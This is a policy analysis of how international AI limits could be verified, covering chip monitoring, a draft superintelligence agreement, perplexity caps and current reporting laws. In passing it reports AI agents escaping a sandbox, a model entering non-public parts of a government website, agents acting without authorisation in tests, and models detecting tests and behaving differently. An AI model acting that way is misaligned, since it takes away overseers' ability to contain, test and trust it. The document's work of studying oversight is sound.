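Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 measures on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. The ratings come from published research, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. They are one engineer's judgement, and secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along. Some measures have versions at different stages, but these examples give a fair picture:

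| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, monitoring of electricity use |
| Near term | Registers of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it electronically |

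Many of the measures usable now work best when the owner of the chips cooperates. For example, software can recognise AI training from a computer cluster's power and network use. It was right 95 per cent of the time in tests on ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who try to deceive. On-site inspection is the main exception, because it is both ready to use and suitable for a treaty between rivals. But it takes a lot of staff, and periodic inspections cannot show what happens between visits.

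A meter on the chip could record its operations continuously. H100s already have counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could falsify the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

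That might be too late, because governments can require such meters only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could erode as early as 2032 or last until about 2036. Developers are also learning to train models on chips in many different places, and have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These are much smaller than the leading models, but if the method comes to work at the leading models' scale, finding the largest data centres will no longer be enough.

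Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known chips largely solvable, while Ansari thinks several of the necessary tools are years away. These views are compatible because Koopmanschap and Barten allow inspectors to shut down whatever they cannot verify. Without better hardware, reliable verification requires either intrusive inspections or idle chips, so governments would have to show foreign inspectors more or stop more legitimate work.

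Ansari found in April 2026 that reporting rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for computation. None included an independent technical way to check those figures or find runs that developers had left out.

### How the draft superintelligence agreement would check its limits

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP, verification would begin before secure meters are available, with a search for existing chips. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, satellite images and information from whistleblowers, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. States would move the chips they found into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory.

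Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant devices to distinguish permitted from forbidden work more precisely, allowing more use of the chips with fewer inspections. The United States and China would also keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust a joint body's findings.

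Satellites could not enforce the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters, since even 100 chips show no distinctive sign from outside. Enforcement would depend heavily on tracking chip sales and on informants. Missing one cluster of 17 chips would matter little, since it would need roughly two to five years to reach the compute cap, depending on its efficiency, but missing hundreds that worked together would matter much more.

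Its restrictions on research are even harder to verify, because someone can develop a better training method with few chips, and the result may be a few pages of code. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and similar sources. These are unlikely to reveal every secret project in a country that punishes people for talking.

Governments would need much of the same apparatus to check that reports were complete as to verify a ban, including a chip register, inspectors and a way to investigate undeclared sites. A state that rejects foreign inspectors under a ban has many of the same reasons to reject them under a reporting duty, such as protecting military and commercial secrets. Starting with procedures avoids a dispute over inspections only if the parties accept unverified reports.

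### Reports that depend on judgement

Counting chips does not help determine whether a developer has reported all its serious incidents. Satellites would also not detect an incident such as an AI agent breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that this happened at OpenAI, and that in September the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models.

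Suppose a treaty required states to report any "serious loss of control". If an agent reached an outside computer for ten seconds, one developer might report it, while another might call it a software fault and record it only in its own files. Inspectors would have to look at those files to check whether a report was due, and even then two honest inspectors might disagree.

Safety assessments have a similar weakness. Assessors with access to the model can repeat a test, but they may not know about an unfavourable test that the developer left out. Repeating a test may also give the same wrong answer, because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that models will become more aware of tests and that current auditing methods will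 work less well.

Limits that depend on an assessment also have these problems. A ban on models with "unacceptable risk" needs someone to judge the risk, just as a duty to report dangerous models does. A cap on computation and a duty to report computation are both easier to verify. For verification, whether a rule depends on a physical quantity or a judgement often matters more than whether it is a limit or a procedure.

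Drafters can leave developers less room to judge what to report. They could require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer it had no permission to use, however harmless the result. They could also require developers to keep their test records, including those of tests that went badly, and give employees the right to report directly to the treaty body. These rules would bring in many trivial reports, but that seems better than letting each developer decide which incidents are trivial.

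Outsiders could also work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. This would be a much better check than a report from the company alone. But Anthropic has chosen to invite these evaluators, whereas a government would be very reluctant to give a rival's evaluators similar access to a military laboratory.

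### A cap on how well models predict text

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss a limit based on something that would track a model's abilities more closely than computation does. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers and successful actions. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better.

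If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity and is about 0.69 in this case. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

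*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this score to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, although he does not know what they will be.

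Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and would allow looser limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. But as Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

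A perplexity cap would account for improvements in pretraining efficiency, which is a clear advantage over a compute cap. If a developer finds a more efficient pretraining method, the model gets a better score from the same computation, and a fixed limit on FLOP would not reflect that improvement.

The score is hard to compare directly across developers because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 1.0, while one that splits it into 1,250 has an average of 0.8 and seems more advanced. Davidmanheim warns that the same effect would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since testers could divide the loss by the number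 of characters instead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has deeper objections to basing a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes work on shared measures. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a good example of what loss misses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss, so a cap just below GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3, even though o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

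Anthropic has warned, Lorica reports, that developers could also use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Progress could then jump when the cap loosened or someone broke it. Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He prefers compute caps, which would also limit the experiments that lead to better methods.

A developer could game a perplexity limit by making a model worse at predicting the test text without making it much less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept this but think the limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number. They think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development, and could be part of a larger set of rules.

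Verifying a perplexity cap would be demanding even if everyone agreed on the measure. Inspectors would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and test text that the developer had never seen, since a model can memorise text from its training data. They would still have to find undeclared models, which would require knowing about the same chips as under a compute cap. A perplexity cap would track ability more closely than a compute cap does, but inspectors could learn much less about compliance from outside the building.

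The discussion led to some disclosure. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors judge its progress, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve less than two weeks later. Neither company had to accept a limit first. But OpenAI had tested its models on its private source code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

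## What the first AI reporting rules have shown

Developers voluntarily disclose some information about their models, but several laws and agreements now call for them, or their governments, to report on AI. The oldest of these duties took effect only in 2025.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Legally binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States | Assess and manage risks to human rights, and report to the other parties | Yes, once in force | Opened for signature September 2024 |
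| US-China incident channel | The two governments | Alert each other to serious incidents | No published duty | Announced September 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | Answer a public questionnaire about managing risks | No | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that supply the EU | Document models; for the most capable, also assess risks and report serious incidents | Yes | August 2025 |
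| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | No | September 2026 |

### The Council of Europe convention

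Each party to the convention must identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must document this work and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. They must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. This duty is procedural, because a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

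The convention's exemptions cover most of the activities that worry people who want fixed limits. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development until someone makes the system available for use. It would therefore not cover a secret military training run or most commercial training runs.

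The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. It still had too few ratifications a year after it opened for signature. Each party must submit its first report within two years of joining, so no government's report can be overdue before the end of 2027, and the absence of reports is not evidence of neglect.

The convention's limited coverage is a more serious weakness. The United States signed in 2024, but China took no part. None of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations was from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The convention may also be hard to revise, since an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

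### The US-China incident channel

The channel began as an American proposal. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters afterwards that Washington had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) says American officials kept their controls on chip exports out of the proposal.

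Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Each statement has one sentence on the channel, and neither defines an incident or obliges a government to report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. A government that kept quiet about an accident would break no published rule, so the channel is closer to the talks without obligations that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed than to a procedural duty.

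Eight weeks later, no public document specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

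A recent accident shows why the definition of a "serious" incident matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, American officials might have considered the intrusion too minor to report, while Chinese officials who discovered it themselves could reasonably have suspected the CIA. An early warning would have been useful, but a channel reserved for "serious" incidents might not have produced one.

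The American government might not have known about the intrusion either. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which exchange messages around the clock. Those messages concern missiles and other forces that the governments control, whereas private companies control the most advanced AI. Al-Sayed notes that some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies tell their government about incidents quickly.

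Al-Sayed also sees an advantage in copying the nuclear centres, whose notices are short and follow a fixed format. Agreeing on a format for AI would make officials settle technical and organisational questions that they could otherwise avoid, and settling them might lead to wider rules.

Neither government has announced that it has sent an alert. This is weak evidence of failure, because there may have been no incident that both would call serious, and they could use a confidential channel without telling anyone. When Al-Sayed wrote on 18 November, the two countries had yet to agree publicly on how to make the channel work at all. The missing definition is more worrying than the missing alerts, since the governments can write one without waiting for an accident. (They may have agreed on one in private, but then companies would not know what to report.)

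Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Reuters account of that interview, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains nothing new about the incident channel.

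The military understanding is substantive, but the report in AsiaOne mentions no written text and no way for either country to check compliance. The presidents will have another chance to settle the details of both arrangements in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What companies must report

The Hiroshima framework is the mildest of the company rules. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had responded by the autumn of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can compare the organisations' methods, but the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies face no penalty for vague ones.

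The EU AI Act goes much further. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce their most serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under the code, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most leading Western developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

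The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is little time for an investigation, so a lack of fines would not yet show that enforcement is weak.

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the law's compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

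The office keeps individual reports confidential. It is due to publish its first summary in January 2027, so the number of reported incidents should soon be easier to judge. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's files or a developer's loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer outside a test can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

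Many worrying events would fall outside that definition. Schwab and colleagues write that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. A developer in California would probably not have had to report most of them if nobody was hurt.

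Gomez and colleagues, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found three related gaps. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, provides a way to add up small incidents with a common cause, or lets anyone escalate a report on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Ten minor intrusions resulting from the same flaw could therefore go unreported, although together they would be a good reason to expect an eleventh. An international agreement that copied these reporting rules would produce little of the evidence that later limits are supposed to be based on.

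California's penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record to assess yet.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. On 3 December, Reuters reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have common standards to apply. Until then, they could usefully check whether each company follows its own policies. But the commitments are voluntary, and nobody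 will know until January whether all six companies met the first deadline.

### What twenty other jurisdictions have adopted

Schwab and colleagues looked beyond the countries that host the leading developers, covering twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions in four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reporting and prohibitions. The first three are mostly procedural. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law.

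Procedural duties rarely apply to the companies that build AI models. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires a developer to evaluate a general-purpose model. Many have set up bodies that study models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find. Binding duties tend to apply to businesses that use AI and already answer to another regulator, such as banks.

The prohibitions are weaker than their number suggests. They restrict uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they restrict the systems' capabilities. For example, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children lets the police prosecute the user afterwards, whereas a rule that no developer may release a model capable of making them would apply before anyone was harmed. Capability caps and Scher and colleagues' limits on training both belong to the rarer group that restricts capabilities.

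These countries host no leading developer and would struggle to enforce a capability ban against a foreign company, so they have good reason to avoid such bans. Their record is weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept. It does show that governments have usually chosen to observe models before restricting them, even in non-binding strategies where they could write whatever they liked.

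### Whether a report has changed a release

No report under these rules is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model. Their design explains much of this. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. The EU code calls for a report by the time the model reaches the market, and in some cases allows the full version up to 15 working days later. Neither requires the developer to wait for a reply. The river treaty in the *Pulp Mills* case, by contrast, imposed a waiting period.

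A report can still affect a release if the developer acts on the findings. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. American government researchers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. Both assessments made a product safer, but neither kept it off the market. Both were also voluntary, so these cases are better evidence for testing than for laws that require it.

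The laws may have had effects that only developers' staff can see. A developer that knows it must publish a risk assessment might drop a dangerous feature months beforehand, just as American agencies redesign projects to avoid a full environmental study. Even the staff might disagree about why they dropped it.

Researchers also disagree about whether European rules will change models elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that a company can cheaply give European regulators a full report and everyone else a brief one without altering the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself. Since a separate version for each market would be expensive, a signatory has good reason to use the safer version everywhere. Both could be right, in which case the EU's reporting duties would have much less effect abroad than its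 safety requirements.

The EU has one power that could turn a report into a restriction. If an assessment points to a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had this power for only four months. If it never uses the power on a model whose own developer has reported a serious danger, that would be much stronger evidence of failure than the lack of action so far.

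### How quickly the rules have changed

Some of these rules changed before they produced any evidence. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text closer to California's law.

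In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a ban of the same kind. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mostly procedural. In both states, legislators tried to pass a limit and settled for reporting requirements. This supports the view that procedural duties are easier to adopt than limits, at least where governors worry about driving away developers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. Those rules combine procedures with required levels of accuracy and security. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks the Act's implementation has been repeatedly delayed and its enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is still under review, although the Commission can change it without new legislation.

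The pattern resembles the recent history of American environmental review. Governments can revise these duties within months under pressure from companies or elections, but they have not yet revised one because of what the reports contained, though it is too early to expect many such revisions. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature's response will be a fairer test. This does not show that a treaty would be as easy to change, because California can amend its own law without the consent of other countries such as China.

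### Whether any duty has become a limit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. California now requires large developers to publish similar frameworks, and the EU code asks its signatories for them. Schwab and colleagues quote a practitioner, Hodes, who calls this sort of process "convergence through practice" and expects voluntary commitments to harden gradually. They also cite Chatham House researchers who expect meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The companies' frameworks fit Hodes's account so far, in that California has made publishing them a legal duty, but no government has replaced the companies' own risk thresholds with a common one.

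SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer commits in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. A procedural duty to publish can therefore create a limit, although the developer sets it.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the way a company words its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Only California's attorney general can take such a dispute to court.

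A company can also loosen its own limit. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that pausing alone would do little good if competitors carried on. Under a treaty that let each state write its own framework, the United States and China could make the same argument about each other.
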